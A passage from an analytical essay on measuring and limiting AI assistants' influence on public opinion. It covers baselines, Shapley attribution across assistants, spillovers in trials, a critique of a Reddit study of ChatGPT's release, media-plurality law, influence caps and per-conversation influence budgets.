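Neutral answers have an effect of their own. In the table, the assistant pulls people towards about 90, and a neutral version would pull them towards 50, which lowers support slightly below the 52 of the world without AI. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 31% of participants changed their opinion after talking to a balanced chatbot, 33% after a chatbot that agreed with them and 59% after one that disagreed. Compared with a world where nobody changes their mind, the opposing chatbot's effect is 59 percentage points, but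 compared with the balanced one it is 28. (Only 83 people took part.)

The same problem arises when measuring influence on language models. In *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026), a neutral text about work made models about 8 points more likely to prefer remote work than no text did. Measured against the neutral text instead of no text, opinions in favour of remote work had a smaller effect and opinions in favour of office work had a larger one.

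The baseline should depend on the decision it informs. A regulator who wants to know how far AI has moved public opinion needs to compare against a world without AI and specify what people would use instead. A developer deciding whether to change its assistant's default answers needs to compare against the neutral version, because it could release that version instead. A rival assistant is a poor baseline for any limit, because every company would pass if the whole industry leaned the same way.

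### Dividing a shift between two assistants

Suppose that two assistants, A and B, each have half the users and lean the same way. If either one closes, its users switch to the other, get the same answers, and support stays at 56. If both close, support falls to 52. Leave-one-out attribution, which measures an assistant's effect by removing it alone, therefore gives each an effect of 0, even though together they shift support by 4 points.

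In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed another method, originally for dividing the gains from cooperation. Applied to assistants, it starts with none, adds them one at a time, and measures how much support changes with each addition. An assistant's Shapley value is the average change in support when it is added, taken over all possible orders.

| Order of arrival | Change when A arrives | Change when B arrives |
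|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 4 | 0 |
| B, then A | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

With n assistants, let v(S) be the shift when only the assistants in the set S are available. The Shapley value of assistant i is the sum, over every set S that doesn't include i, of

[ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of assistants in S, and the first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the assistants in S arrive before i. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions: the values add up to the total shift, assistants that always make the same difference get equal values, an assistant that never makes a difference gets zero, and when two separate problems are combined, each assistant's value is the sum of its values in the two.

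The two methods agree only when users don't switch.

| What A's users do if A closes | Shift with B alone | Leave-one-out, each | Shapley value, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All switch to B | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Half switch to B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| None switch to B | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Shapley values also give odd results. If A had 80% of the users and B had 20%, and everyone would still switch if their assistant were unavailable, each assistant would get 2 points because either could replace the other. If A's owner relaunched it as two brands with identical answers, the three interchangeable assistants would get 4/3 points each. The owner's total would rise from 2 to 2.67 points although nobody's answers had changed.

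The evaluator also has to estimate v for combinations of assistants that have never existed. Even with good estimates, limiting each assistant's share isn't enough, because two assistants with 2 points each both pass the 3-point limit while together moving support by 4. An evaluator should therefore test the combined shift first and use Shapley values only to decide who should reduce it.

### Why a small trial underestimates a large release

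Interference occurs when one person's treatment changes another person's outcome. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes personal exposure, a person's own use of AI, from ambient exposure, which reaches people through institutions and through others who use AI.

The same thing happens on social media. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) gives the example of a person whom researchers switch to a chronological feed. The person's friends still share posts that an algorithm picked, so the algorithm still affects what the person sees.

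The fixed-source model shows how large the error can be. Suppose λ = 0.3 and β = 0.05, and researchers give the assistant to a few users whose friends don't have it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume people give all their social attention to friends and none to their own current opinion. The friends' opinions don't change, so each user shifts by (1 − λ)β = 0.035 of the gap between the friends' average opinion and the assistant's position.

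When everyone has the assistant, the friends shift as well and pass on part of their shift. The total is then the influence share calculated earlier, about 0.104, so the trial finds only a third of it. (If people gave half of their social attention to their own current opinion, the trial would find 0.052, which is still only half.)

A larger trial doesn't help if it randomizes individuals. Suppose that people mix so freely that everyone hears the population's average opinion.

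| Share of people with the assistant | Shift among users | Shift among non-users | Difference between them | Shift in the average opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A handful | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.043 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.012 |
| 50% | 0.072 | 0.039 | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| 80% | 0.092 | 0.060 | 0.032 | 0.085 |
| Everyone | 0.104 | none left | none left | 0.104 |

As the assistant spreads, the difference between users and non-users shrinks slightly while the true effect grows. Non-users shift too, so researchers who treat them as a world without AI miss part of the effect. Allowing for interference can even change the sign of a result, as it did for the main result of one of the two field experiments in *Estimating Total Effects in Bipartite Experiments with Spillovers and Partial Eligibility* (Tan, Bayati and colleagues, 2025).

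In *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, Felton (2026) describes the same gap in the debate about teenagers' mental health. Most trials ask one person to quit social media while nearly all their friends stay on it, but critics worry about the effects of a whole generation joining. Felton adds that quitting after years of use may not undo what joining did, and that trials of one to three weeks can't show the effects of years of use. All three differences between these trials and the critics' concern also apply to assistants.

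### Experiments on whole communities

The most direct remedy is to randomize groups of people who mostly talk to one another, such as schools, towns or clusters of friends. Everyone in some groups gets the assistant and nobody in the others does. Felton suggests using such trials to study widespread access to generative AI.

In a two-stage design, researchers first randomly choose what share of each group will get the assistant, then randomly choose who within the group gets it. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) traces the design to Hudgens and Halloran, who in 2008 defined four effects that it can separate. The 50% row of the table above, compared with a group where nobody has the assistant, gives an example of each. The direct effect is the difference between users and non-users in the same group (0.033), and the indirect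 effect is the shift among non-users (0.039). Their sum is the total effect on users (0.072). The overall effect is the shift in the group's average (0.055).

Varying the share of people treated matters because spillovers may not grow in proportion to it. *Higher-order Spillover Effects Under Partial Interference* (2026) describes a trial that spread health information in villages, in which the spillover among treated people rose and then fell as the share treated grew. The likely reason is that people in heavily treated villages had already heard the information from others.

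The design assumes that influence stays within each group, which is hard to arrange for people who talk online. If each member of the community gives a fifth of their social attention to outsiders who don't have the assistant, a trial that gives the assistant to the whole community would measure a shift of 0.075 instead of 0.104. There are also fewer groups than people, so chance differences between groups matter more.

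A staggered release takes little extra work because developers often launch products in some places before others. Places still waiting for the assistant serve as the baseline for places that already have it. This works best if the developer chooses the order at random, since companies normally start where they expect the most demand. The baseline disappears when the last place gets the assistant, so an eight-week rollout can't reveal an effect that takes two years to build up.

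*Design-Based Weighted Regression Estimators for Average and Conditional Spillover Effects* (2025) mentions switchback experiments, in which everyone has the treatment in some periods and nobody has it in others. Treated people have no untreated neighbours, but opinions carry over from one period to the next. If the assistant is on and off at alternate steps, our model population differs by only 0.020 between on and off periods. With ten-step periods and a survey at the end of each, the difference is 0.100, close to the full effect.

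### Outages, bans and cohorts

An outage or a government ban removes the assistant for everyone at once, so its effect can be studied without an experiment. *Beyond Code* (2025) uses a national ban on ChatGPT to study software developers. Some developers may have kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, which disguises a user's location, and others may have switched to GitHub Copilot. Either would make the ban's effect look smaller than it was, though the paper reports no significant distortion.

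Switching would be a greater problem for measuring effects on opinion today, because a ban on one assistant is a leave-one-out test. If two assistants had the same lean, banning one would show no effect. A ban also measures the effect of quitting. If a step in our model is a month, a one-month ban on all assistants reduces the shift only from 0.104 to 0.073. An outage of a few hours is far too short to measure influence on opinion, but it could show where users go when their usual assistant is unavailable, which is the information needed for the Shapley calculation.

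Cohort studies follow the same people for years, recording their AI use and what happens to them. Parikh and colleagues propose them for studying AI's effects on health, arguing that a short experiment with one task is like studying diet by measuring a single meal. They suggest designing each study to imitate the randomized trial that researchers would run if they could. In their example, researchers would spend 12 months following 13- to 17-year-olds with no previous diagnosis of depression, combining app logs with the teenagers' own reports, and record who becomes depressed.

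The design would carry over to opinions with a few changes. Researchers would survey people's views on a fixed list of questions several times a year, record how often they discussed each question with an assistant, and ask whether their friends used one. Without the last item, someone who had not discussed a question with an assistant would count as untreated even if everyone around them had changed their mind.

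In a cohort study, researchers don't assign people to use an assistant, so users and non-users differ from the start. In the American survey that Parikh and colleagues analyse, 73% of adults who hadn't finished high school rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a bachelor's degree. Education also affects opinions, and researchers would have to adjust for it and for much else. The assistant changes with every update, so "a year of ChatGPT" is a different exposure in 2024 than in 2026. Parikh and colleagues suggest treating a change of policy or version as a natural experiment, but researchers would need company data on when a version changed and who received it.

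### Online comments before and after ChatGPT

A product's release also creates a natural experiment. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai et al., 2026) studies how ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 changed r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, using 6,882,091 posts and comments by 334,002 authors.

Wang and colleagues scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by comparing its phrases with those that Democrats and Republicans used in Congress in 2021. They then classed commenters as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning by their average score between June and 1 December 2021. The baseline combined opinions before release with a control year. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they took the change in comments from September–November 2022 to December 2022–February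 2023 and subtracted the change between the same months a year earlier to remove seasonal patterns.

Comments by liberal-leaning authors moved 0.0030 in the liberal direction, and those by conservative-leaning authors moved 0.0026 in the conservative direction. Wang and colleagues say this is enough to move a median comment into the most extreme 30% on its side. They attribute the shift to language models' tendency to agree with the post they reply to. Hostility fell by about 0.004 in both groups.

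The table gives the published coefficients for each period as scores relative to the same authors' comments in autumn 2021. A plus sign means a conservative shift.

| Period | Liberal-leaning authors | Conservative-leaning authors |
|---|---|---|
| September–November 2021 | 0 | 0 |
| December 2021–February 2022 | +0.0029 | −0.0029 |
| September–November 2022 | +0.0043 | −0.0020 |
| December 2022–February 2023, after the release | +0.0042 | −0.0023 |

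After ChatGPT's release, neither group moved much, and the gap between them narrowed very slightly. Nearly all of the estimated polarization comes from the control year, when both groups moved towards the centre.

The most likely cause is how Wang and colleagues sorted the authors. They labeled people using a period that included the autumn of 2021, so an author who happened to use a few liberal phrases that autumn got a liberal label. Their later comments were less liberal on average because the coincidence didn't repeat, an effect known as regression to the mean. This would also explain why the estimated effect was about four times as large among less active authors, whose labels rested on fewer comments. Wang and colleagues think that these authors used ChatGPT more, partly because their comments grew longer relative to the control year. But the comments of the liberal-leaning ones became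 about 0.2 words shorter after ChatGPT's release, and their apparent growth of 3.1 words comes from a fall of 3.2 words in the control year.

One of their checks supports this reading. When they ran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out a year earlier, they found shifts of +0.0033 for liberal-leaning authors and −0.0030 for conservative-leaning authors. They take this as evidence against an existing trend towards polarization. But a fake release should have an effect of about zero, and an effect equal and opposite to the main result suggests that the winter of 2021–22 was the unusual one. Judging by these coefficients, using 2020–21 as the control year would have almost eliminated the measured effect of the real release.

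The amount of AI text on Reddit also looks too small to explain the shift. *Machines in the Crowd?* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) estimated that machine-generated text in r/politics peaked at 1.28% of long comments, in September 2023. To cause a shift of 0.003 on their own, those comments would each have to be 0.23 more extreme, nearly seven times the standard deviation of all comments. La Cava and colleagues call their method very conservative, but even if there were ten times as much AI text, it would have to be more extreme by two thirds of a standard deviation. *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the share across Reddit at 2.45% in October 2024. Its estimate for January 2022, before ChatGPT existed, was 1.31%, so some of the text it counted as AI-generated was probably written by people.

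Wang and colleagues classified comments as written with AI help if they were among the 30% that their detector rated least human. The detector gave the average comment only a 29% chance of being written by a human, although most of the comments date from before ChatGPT. Their measure of political slant is also crude, since none of the seven machine-learning classifiers they tried explained more than 0.1% of its variation.

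The fall in hostility doesn't depend on the control year in the same way, because hostility barely changed in the winter of 2021–22. But the autumn of 2022 had a midterm election campaign, unlike the autumn of 2021, so hostility may have fallen because people calmed down after the vote. Wang and colleagues tested whether the election explained the shift in slant but report no such test for hostility. They also caution that their results cover what people posted, not what they believed, and only in the first three months after the release.

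### When only a model can supply the baseline

Large populations without AI are becoming hard to find, and for many questions nobody surveyed opinions before AI came into use. The remaining option is to calculate the baseline from a model, as Tsirtsis and colleagues did when they compared the equilibrium with and without an AI editor. If the model includes random events, researchers can run the simulation twice with the same events, once with the assistant and once without it.

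A calculated baseline depends on the model's settings. Suppose a survey finds an average opinion of 0.56 in a population with balanced weights, where everyone uses an assistant with β = 0.05 and a position of 0.8. We can solve the fixed-source formula for the average without the assistant.

| Assumed stubbornness λ | Influence share | Average opinion without the assistant | Shift due to the assistant |
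|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.45 | +0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.53 | +0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 | 0.55 | +0.01 |

The survey is the same in every row. With λ = 0.1, the assistant has moved the average from mildly against to mildly in favour, and with λ = 0.6 it has hardly changed it. A developer that reports only the last row isn't lying, but it has determined the conclusion by choosing λ. It should report the whole range, with the evidence for each value of λ.

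Trials can narrow that range even when they can't reproduce the counterfactual world. Researchers could estimate λ and β in a few communities, use the model to predict the shift in opinion when everyone in another community gets the assistant, and then test the prediction with a trial there. If the model predicts a shift of 0.104 and the trial finds 0.04, researchers shouldn't use the model to set the baseline for a whole country.

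Developers can also compare two versions of an assistant by releasing them in different communities. This doesn't require data from a world without AI, but it measures only the difference between the versions, so it misses any lean they share. Surveying people before each new release would at least preserve a baseline for that release.

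## Capping the share of influence that one source may have

An assistant's influence share measures how much the population's long-run average opinion depends on the assistant, whatever position the assistant takes. Capping this share therefore limits the damage from leans that nobody has measured yet or that a developer might introduce later. Setting the cap doesn't require estimating what opinions would be without the assistant. The best-known argument for such a cap is about accuracy.

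### When a crowd's errors cancel

Golub and Jackson consider a group estimating a true value, μ. Each person starts with an estimate that is right on average but has a random error independent of everyone else's. The group then follows the DeGroot model until it reaches a consensus. Golub and Jackson prove that this consensus approaches μ as the group grows if and only if the largest influence share shrinks to zero.

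The proof uses the variance of the consensus. The consensus is π₁x₁(0) + … + πₙxₙ(0), and if each person's error has variance σ², independence gives the consensus a variance of

σ²(π₁² + π₂² + … + πₙ²)

Each squared share is at most that share times the largest one, and the shares sum to 1, so the bracket is at most the largest share. If the largest share shrinks to zero, so does the variance, and the consensus is almost certain to be close to μ. But if one source always keeps a share of at least s, the variance never falls below σ²s², however many other people join. (Golub and Jackson let the variances differ as long as none is below a floor. Their printed proof then uses the floor as a ceiling, but this does no harm, because an opinion between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 1/4.)

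The theorem doesn't say how large a share is too large in a population of a given size. For that we can use the effective number of voices,

1 / (π₁² + π₂² + … + πₙ²)

which is the number of equally influential people whose consensus would be equally accurate. If 1,000 people have equal shares, the effective number is 1,000. If a source no more accurate than any of them takes 10% and the others split the rest, it falls to about 92.

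| Share of the one source | Effective voices among 1,000 people | Effective voices among a million people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 926 | 9,903 |
| 3% | 543 | 1,110 |
| 10% | 92.5 | 100 |
| 30% | 11 | 11 |

If one source has a share c of the total influence, the effective number of voices is below 1/c², however large the population. Keeping about 1,000 effective voices in a large country would require a cap of about 3%.

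The effective number of voices may be much smaller on obscure questions. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the model to include people who start without an opinion. Each person who has one then has influence roughly in proportion to the number of people who are closer to them in the network than to anyone else with an opinion. If only ten people in a thousand start with a view on covenant marriage, there are at most ten effective voices. An assistant with a view would be one step away from all its users, so it could easily outweigh those ten people.

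Whether people's errors are independent matters as much as the share of influence each source has. In *When is Society Susceptible to Manipulation?*, Mostagir, Ozdaglar and Siderius show that a company or government that interferes with people's learning can exploit the same forces that make crowds wise.

### Influence that audience figures miss

In the DeGroot model, the share of an assistant depends on how much it listens as well as on how much people listen to it. Suppose everyone gives it a weight β, and it gives the public a weight δ when it updates its own position. One of Golub and Jackson's examples, a leader whom everybody watches, then gives

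influence share = β / (β + δ)

If β and δ are both 0.01, the assistant has half of all the influence, although each person gives it only 1% of their attention. To stay within a 10% cap, it would have to listen to the public at least nine times as much as the public listens to it. An assistant that never listens has a share of 1, so in this model it exceeds any cap below 100%.

Someone with a tiny audience can also have a large share of the influence. In another of their examples, people stand in a line and each gives most of their attention to the person in front. If that weight is 0.9, and the person at the front gives the same weight to their own opinion, that person has 89% of the influence in a long line, even though only one other person listens to them directly.

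*Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) studies "forceful" agents, such as media outlets or community leaders, who can influence the people they meet without changing their own views. When two ordinary people meet, both adopt the average of their opinions. Everyone, including the forceful, sometimes learns from someone else, so the population still reaches a consensus, but which opinion they agree on depends on the order of the meetings. The paper measures harm by excess influence, which is a person's expected share of influence on the consensus minus the 1/n they would have in a population of n people if nobody were forceful.

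A forceful person's excess influence depends on their position in the network. In one example, six people form two groups of three with a single link between the groups. If the forceful tie is that link, each person in the forceful person's group has a 0.21 share of the influence, and each person in the other group has 0.125. If the tie is inside a group, only the two people it connects have shares that differ from 1/6. A 25% cap per person would allow the first case, even though one group has 62.5% of the influence.

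Acemoglu and colleagues also conclude that the distortion vanishes in large, well-connected societies if the number of forceful agents stays fixed and each influences a fixed number of people. An assistant that gains users as the population grows doesn't meet the second condition.

### Legal limits on opinion power

Several countries already limit how much influence over public opinion a media company may have. Germany has the clearest numerical limit, set out in a state treaty (Gesetze Bayern, *§ 60 Sicherung der Meinungsvielfalt im Fernsehen*). A company may run any number of national television channels unless this gives it dominant power over opinion ("vorherrschende Meinungsmacht"). The law presumes such power when the company's channels together average 30% of the audience over a year. The threshold falls to 25% if the company dominates a related media market, or if its combined influence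 in that market and television equals that of a 30% television audience.

A company over the limit can't get licences for more channels. It must sell stakes, reduce its position in the related market or take measures to protect diversity, such as giving airtime to others. If it doesn't, regulators withdraw licences without compensation until it no longer has dominant power. The rule covers only private national television, as Media Ownership Monitor's *Rechtliche Bestandsaufnahme* explains, so an AI company without a television channel could have any share of the public's attention without breaking it.

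Britain has no fixed numerical cap. Ministers can intervene in a media merger to protect "a sufficient plurality of persons with control of the media enterprises" that serve each audience (UK government notice, 2026). In November 2026 the culture secretary used these powers on Sky's £1.6 billion bid for ITV's broadcasting and streaming business, according to Law360's *Gov't To Probe Sky's £1.6B ITV Buy Over Public Interest*.

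*Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age*, by the economist Andrea Prat for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how officials measured plurality in an earlier case. Rupert Murdoch's 21st Century Fox tried to buy the rest of Sky in 2017. The European Commission found no threat to competition. But Britain's competition authority used a survey of 2,894 people to estimate each company's share of the public's attention to news. Sky had about 6% and Murdoch's newspapers about 3%, which together would have made the third-largest news provider. The authority recommended allowing the deal only if Fox sold Sky News, and the merger never went through.

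In 2003 the American regulator, the FCC, tried a formula called the Diversity Index. It gave television, radio, newspapers and the internet fixed weights and split each weight equally among the outlets of that type in a local market, so in New York the *Staten Island Advance* counted as much as *The New York Times*. A court rejected the index for its "irrational assumptions and inconsistencies".

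Prat's alternative is the attention share, the fraction of each person's news time that goes to a source, averaged over everyone. In Prat's example, 10 million people watch only one channel, TV1. Another 5 million divide their time equally between TV2 and a newspaper, and the last 5 million divide theirs among TV2 and three other sources.

| Source | People who use it | Attention share |
|---|---|---|
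| TV1 | 10 million | 50% |
| TV2 | 10 million | 18.75% |
| First newspaper | 5 million | 12.5% |
| Each of the three other sources | 5 million | 6.25% |

Two TV channels can have equal audiences even if one of them is the only source for half the country. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organization's power as its ability to make people vote differently than they would with unbiased reporting, and derives an upper limit on it. In the simplest case, a fraction m of voters believe whichever one of their sources they follow, and the rest can't be swayed. A source can then sway at most a fraction of voters equal to m times its attention share.

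Kennedy and Prat (2019) calculated attention shares from a survey that recorded which sources each person used. The survey didn't record how much time people spent on each source, so they assumed that people split their attention equally among their sources. Columbia Business School reports that in each of the 36 countries, at least one media organization had a share of 8% or more. If a quarter of voters are easily swayed, an organization with an 8% share could swing 2% of the vote.

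No regulator appears to have applied any of these measures to an AI assistant. The British test applies only to mergers, so an assistant that grows by attracting users never triggers it. Attention shares would be the easiest measure to extend to assistants, though Prat urges caution with platforms whose algorithms choose the content. Attention shares also leave out what people pass on to one another, so the person at the front of the line would have almost none.

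### What a cap costs in accuracy

Golub and Jackson make an exception for sources whose information is better than everyone else's. If errors are independent, the most accurate consensus weights each source in proportion to one over its error variance. If each person's error variance is σ² and an assistant's is σ²/200, the assistant is as accurate as the average of 200 people's estimates. Alongside 1,000 independent people, its optimal weight is 200/1,200, or one sixth, so a 10% cap would be too low.

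The table shows what this costs. It measures accuracy by the number of independent people whose average would be as good.

| Error variance of the assistant | Best share | Accuracy at the best share | Accuracy at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ² (same as one person) | 0.1% | 1,001 people | 92.5 people |
| σ²/200 | 17% | 1,200 people | 1,163 people |
| σ²/1,000 | 50% | 2,000 people | 1,220 people |
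| σ²/9,000 | 90% | 10,000 people | 1,233 people |

In the second row, the cap reduces accuracy by only 3%, but the loss becomes large when the assistant is better than the whole crowd. In the first row, an assistant no better than one person does enormous harm with a 10% share of influence, so a 10% cap is too high to protect against a bad source.

A real crowd of 1,000 people is less accurate than 1,000 independent people, because its members read the same newspapers and make the same mistakes. If the correlation between any two people's errors is just 0.01, the crowd is only as accurate as 91 independent people. Giving one ordinary source a 10% share of the influence in an independent crowd causes about the same loss. An assistant with an error variance of σ²/200, and errors unrelated to the crowd's, should then get a weight of 69%. Capping it at 10% would reduce the accuracy of the consensus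 from that of 291 independent people to that of 112.

Capping an assistant's influence can make public opinion less accurate on factual questions. This is a serious objection to using one cap for every question, but it applies only if the assistant doesn't share the public's mistakes, which needs testing because assistants learn from what the public writes. One answer is to set a higher cap for factual questions on which independent evaluators have tested the assistant's accuracy, and a lower one elsewhere. For questions of value, there is no true value μ to estimate, so a cap doesn't reduce accuracy. The argument for a cap on those questions is that public opinion should depend on many people's judgement, and the effective number of voices still measures how far it does.

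### Several assistants with the same lean

Suppose five companies' assistants each have an influence share of 6% and the public has the other 70%. All five are under a 10% cap, but if they lean the same way, they act as one source with a 30% share. Tsirtsis and colleagues found similar biases in models from different companies, and the six models that Hewitt and colleagues tested moved opinions in similar ways.

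The cap can allow for this by using correlations. If pᵢ is the share of assistant i and rᵢⱼ is the correlation between the errors of assistants i and j, their joint share is the square root of the sum, over all ordered pairs including each assistant with itself, of

pᵢ × pⱼ × rᵢⱼ

This is the share at which a single source would add the same variance to the consensus. The table assumes that each assistant is as accurate as one person and that the public consists of 1,000 independent people.

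| Correlation between the five assistants | Joint share | Effective voices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 54 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 18 |
| 1 | 30% | 11 |

With a 15% cap on the joint share, the five would pass only if the correlation were below about 0.06. A company couldn't get around the cap by selling the same assistant under two names, because the two would have a correlation of 1 and their shares would add up.

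The same applies to one company's different products. *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) models people who misreport their opinions on several channels to pull the consensus their way. A person's influence share is the sum of their shares on each channel, but their power to manipulate depends on the squares of those shares. Splitting a 10% share equally between two channels halves that power if the penalty for lying is the same on both, because each lie is penalized separately. A developer can change its app, search summaries and writing tool by altering one underlying model, so an evaluator should add up the shares before squaring them.

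A new company could breach a joint cap because of what its rivals' assistants already do, and regulators would have to decide who should cut back. The Shapley values of the last section are one way to decide. Assistants may also agree because they are all correct, so for factual questions the correlation should measure shared errors, not shared answers. For questions of value, nobody can tell which shared answers are errors, so evaluators would have to count any shared departure from the public's average view.

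### An assistant that repeats the public's views

The aggregator that Acemoglu and colleagues modelled in 2026 adds no opinion of its own, so its influence share is technically zero however much people rely on it. But it changes how much influence each person has. For Ana, Ben and Cara, the effective number of voices is 2.7 without it. An aggregator that updates slowly and learns equally from all three raises this to 2.9, and one that learns only from Cara lowers it to 2.1. So an evaluator can trace influence back through the aggregator and cap the shares of the people or groups it learned from.

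In Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model, manipulation distorts the consensus only if the people with the most power to manipulate also hold unusual opinions. By that reasoning, an assistant that gives typical answers does little harm even with a large share of influence.

But the developer can change those answers with the next update, after people have come to rely on the assistant. The German rule avoids the same problem by counting a broadcaster's audience regardless of what its channels broadcast. A similar rule for assistants would calculate an assistant's share as if it were a fixed source with a position of its own, and apply a second, looser cap to that figure. This would limit the power to cause distortion as well as the distortion that already exists.

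### Estimating a real assistant's share

A survey like Kennedy and Prat's could provide an estimate of the assistant weight β, but it would have to ask how people divide their attention on a particular issue among assistants, news outlets and other people. Nielsen describes surveys in nine countries that already ask how people use generative AI and what they think of its use in news, so researchers could add questions about attention to those surveys.

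Suppose the 13% of Americans who get news from chatbots each give them a fifth of their social attention, a figure invented for illustration. Averaged over all Americans, β is then 0.026. If people mix freely and all have the same stubbornness λ, the fixed-source formula gives the chatbots' combined share of influence.

| Stubbornness λ | Influence share |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 6% |
| 0.6 | 2% |

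So the same survey answers could put chatbots well above a 10% cap or far below it. The estimate also leaves out AI summaries in search results, which reach more people.

Researchers could measure the share without a separate estimate of λ by comparing two versions of an assistant in different communities, as the last section suggested. In the fixed-source model, if one version's position were 0.1 higher than the other's and the share were 10%, the average opinion would be 0.01 higher in the communities with that version.

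A difference as small as 0.01 is hard to detect. If opinions have a variance of 0.08, detecting it reliably would take about 12,500 people in each group, and more because members of a community tend to resemble one another. The study would also have to run long enough for opinions to settle. Deliberately changing the political answers that a million people receive would be hard to defend, so researchers would do better to use updates that developers already plan to release, and to stagger them across communities.

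Until such studies narrow the range, a cap makes more sense as a trigger for investigation than as a ban. Prat's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a similar proposal for media mergers from the Stigler Committee, a group of experts on digital platforms. A company whose share of attention exceeded a threshold would face a review of its effect on plurality in addition to the usual competition review. For an assistant, the trigger could be the upper end of the estimated range, which would give a developer who wanted to avoid a review a reason to pay for better evidence.

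## Dividing a population limit into limits per user and per conversation

A cap on influence share limits an assistant's long-run effect on a whole population, but a developer controls only what happens in conversations. We therefore need an influence budget, a limit on the assistant's influence in one conversation or on one user, derived from the collective limit. The Friedkin-Johnsen model makes this derivation possible because, in it, a steady push of a given size can change people's opinions by only a limited amount.

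### The basic bound

Let T be the rule that gives everyone's next opinion without the assistant, and T′ the rule with it. Suppose that, for any two sets of opinions, T shrinks the largest difference in any one person's opinion to at most c times its size, with c below 1. Suppose also that the assistant changes each person's update by at most e, whatever opinions people currently hold.

Let x* be the settled opinions without the assistant, x̃ the settled opinions with it, and D the largest gap between them for any one person. Settled opinions don't change, so x* = T(x*) and x̃ = T′(x̃). We can split the gap between T′(x̃) and T(x*) at T(x̃). The first part, from T′(x̃) to T(x̃), is at most e, because both rules start from the same opinions. The second, from T(x̃) to T(x*), is at most cD, because T shrinks distances. So D ≤ e + cD, which gives

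D ≤ e / (1 − c)

*On U-startpoints and U-fixed points in quasi-uniform spaces* (2026) proves this in a much more abstract setting and points out that the bound gets worse as c approaches 1.

The bound holds even if opinions never settle, as long as both worlds start from the same opinions. This follows from the sum of fading shifts in the earlier section on averaging. It matters because individual opinions kept changing indefinitely in some of the simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues.

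### A worked budget

Suppose λ = 0.3, so c = 0.7, and no settled opinion may shift by more than 0.05. Then e can be at most 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015, or 1.5 points per step on a 100-point scale.

A fixed source changes a person's update by (1 − λ)β times the distance between its position and what the person hears from others. That distance is at most 1, so 0.7β ≤ 0.015 and β is at most 0.021. The exact influence share formula gives a slightly higher limit of 0.023. The 0.021 bound is stricter because it doesn't account for people who listen to the assistant giving other people a little less weight, which makes differences shrink faster.

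If people discuss the question with the assistant ten times per step, each conversation may move them by at most 0.0015, which corresponds to a β of about 0.002. The persuaders in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues moved people by 0.094, over sixty times as much. A developer would also struggle to show that an assistant stays within this limit. If individual changes vary as much as they did among the Groningen students, detecting a shift of 0.0015 would take nearly 120,000 people in each group.

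The same budget applies to an assistant that edits posts, so the average edit across everything a person reads may be at most 0.021. In one example from Tsirtsis and colleagues, a Llama model's edit raised a feminist post's score from 0.70 to 0.97. If a twelfth of the posts in someone's feed had edits that large in the same direction, they would use up the budget.

### Where the bound fails

The budget depends heavily on λ.

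| Stubbornness λ | Largest shift for each unit of e | Largest e for a shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.030 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.015 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.005 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.0005 |
| 0 (DeGroot) | no limit | none |

In the DeGroot model, c = 1, so no budget e above zero can guarantee that the shift stays within a limit permanently. We can still limit the shift over a fixed period, because after t steps it is at most t × e. Keeping it below 0.05 for 60 monthly steps requires an e of about 0.0008, which is an eighteenth of the budget for λ = 0.3.

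Bounded confidence models have no suitable c either. In the earlier example of two camps that merge, changing Emil's initial opinion by 0.0001 changes his final opinion by about 0.16, or 1,600 times as much.

The bound can also fail when people always return to their old opinions, but more and more slowly. *On U-startpoints and U-fixed points in quasi-uniform spaces* gives the example of a distance x that becomes x − x² at each step. The distance shrinks to zero, but no single c below 1 bounds the ratio of each distance to the previous one.

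Real persuasion may fade in a similar way. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 0.094, and the remaining shift x becomes x − 6.5x² each month. Then 39% is left after one month and between 11% and 18% after five to ten months, which is close to what the experiments found, though two studies can't establish such a curve. Under a steady monthly push of e, the shift settles where 6.5x² = e. For e = 0.015 the settled shift is 0.048, just inside the limit. For e = 0.0015 it is 0.015, three times the bound for λ = 0.3. So small pushes may add up to more than a budget based on the Friedkin-Johnsen model allows for.

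### Pushes that cancel and pushes that add up

Suppose an assistant moves the opinion of each of a million users by one point on a 100-point scale. If a separate coin toss decides the direction for each user, the pushes almost cancel, and the mean opinion typically moves by about 0.001 points. If the assistant pushes everyone in the same direction, the mean moves by one point. Someone who reads a single conversation sees a push of one point in both cases.

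A slight common lean undoes most of the cancellation. If the correlation between any two users' pushes is r, the mean of a very large population typically moves by about √r points. With r = 0.01, that is 0.1 points, a hundred times as much as with independent pushes.

A budget should therefore limit the direction that users' pushes have in common as well as their size. If everyone is equally stubborn and gᵢ is the push on person i at every step, with a plus or minus sign for its direction, then

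shift in the mean = (share of 1 × g₁ + … + share of n × gₙ) / λ

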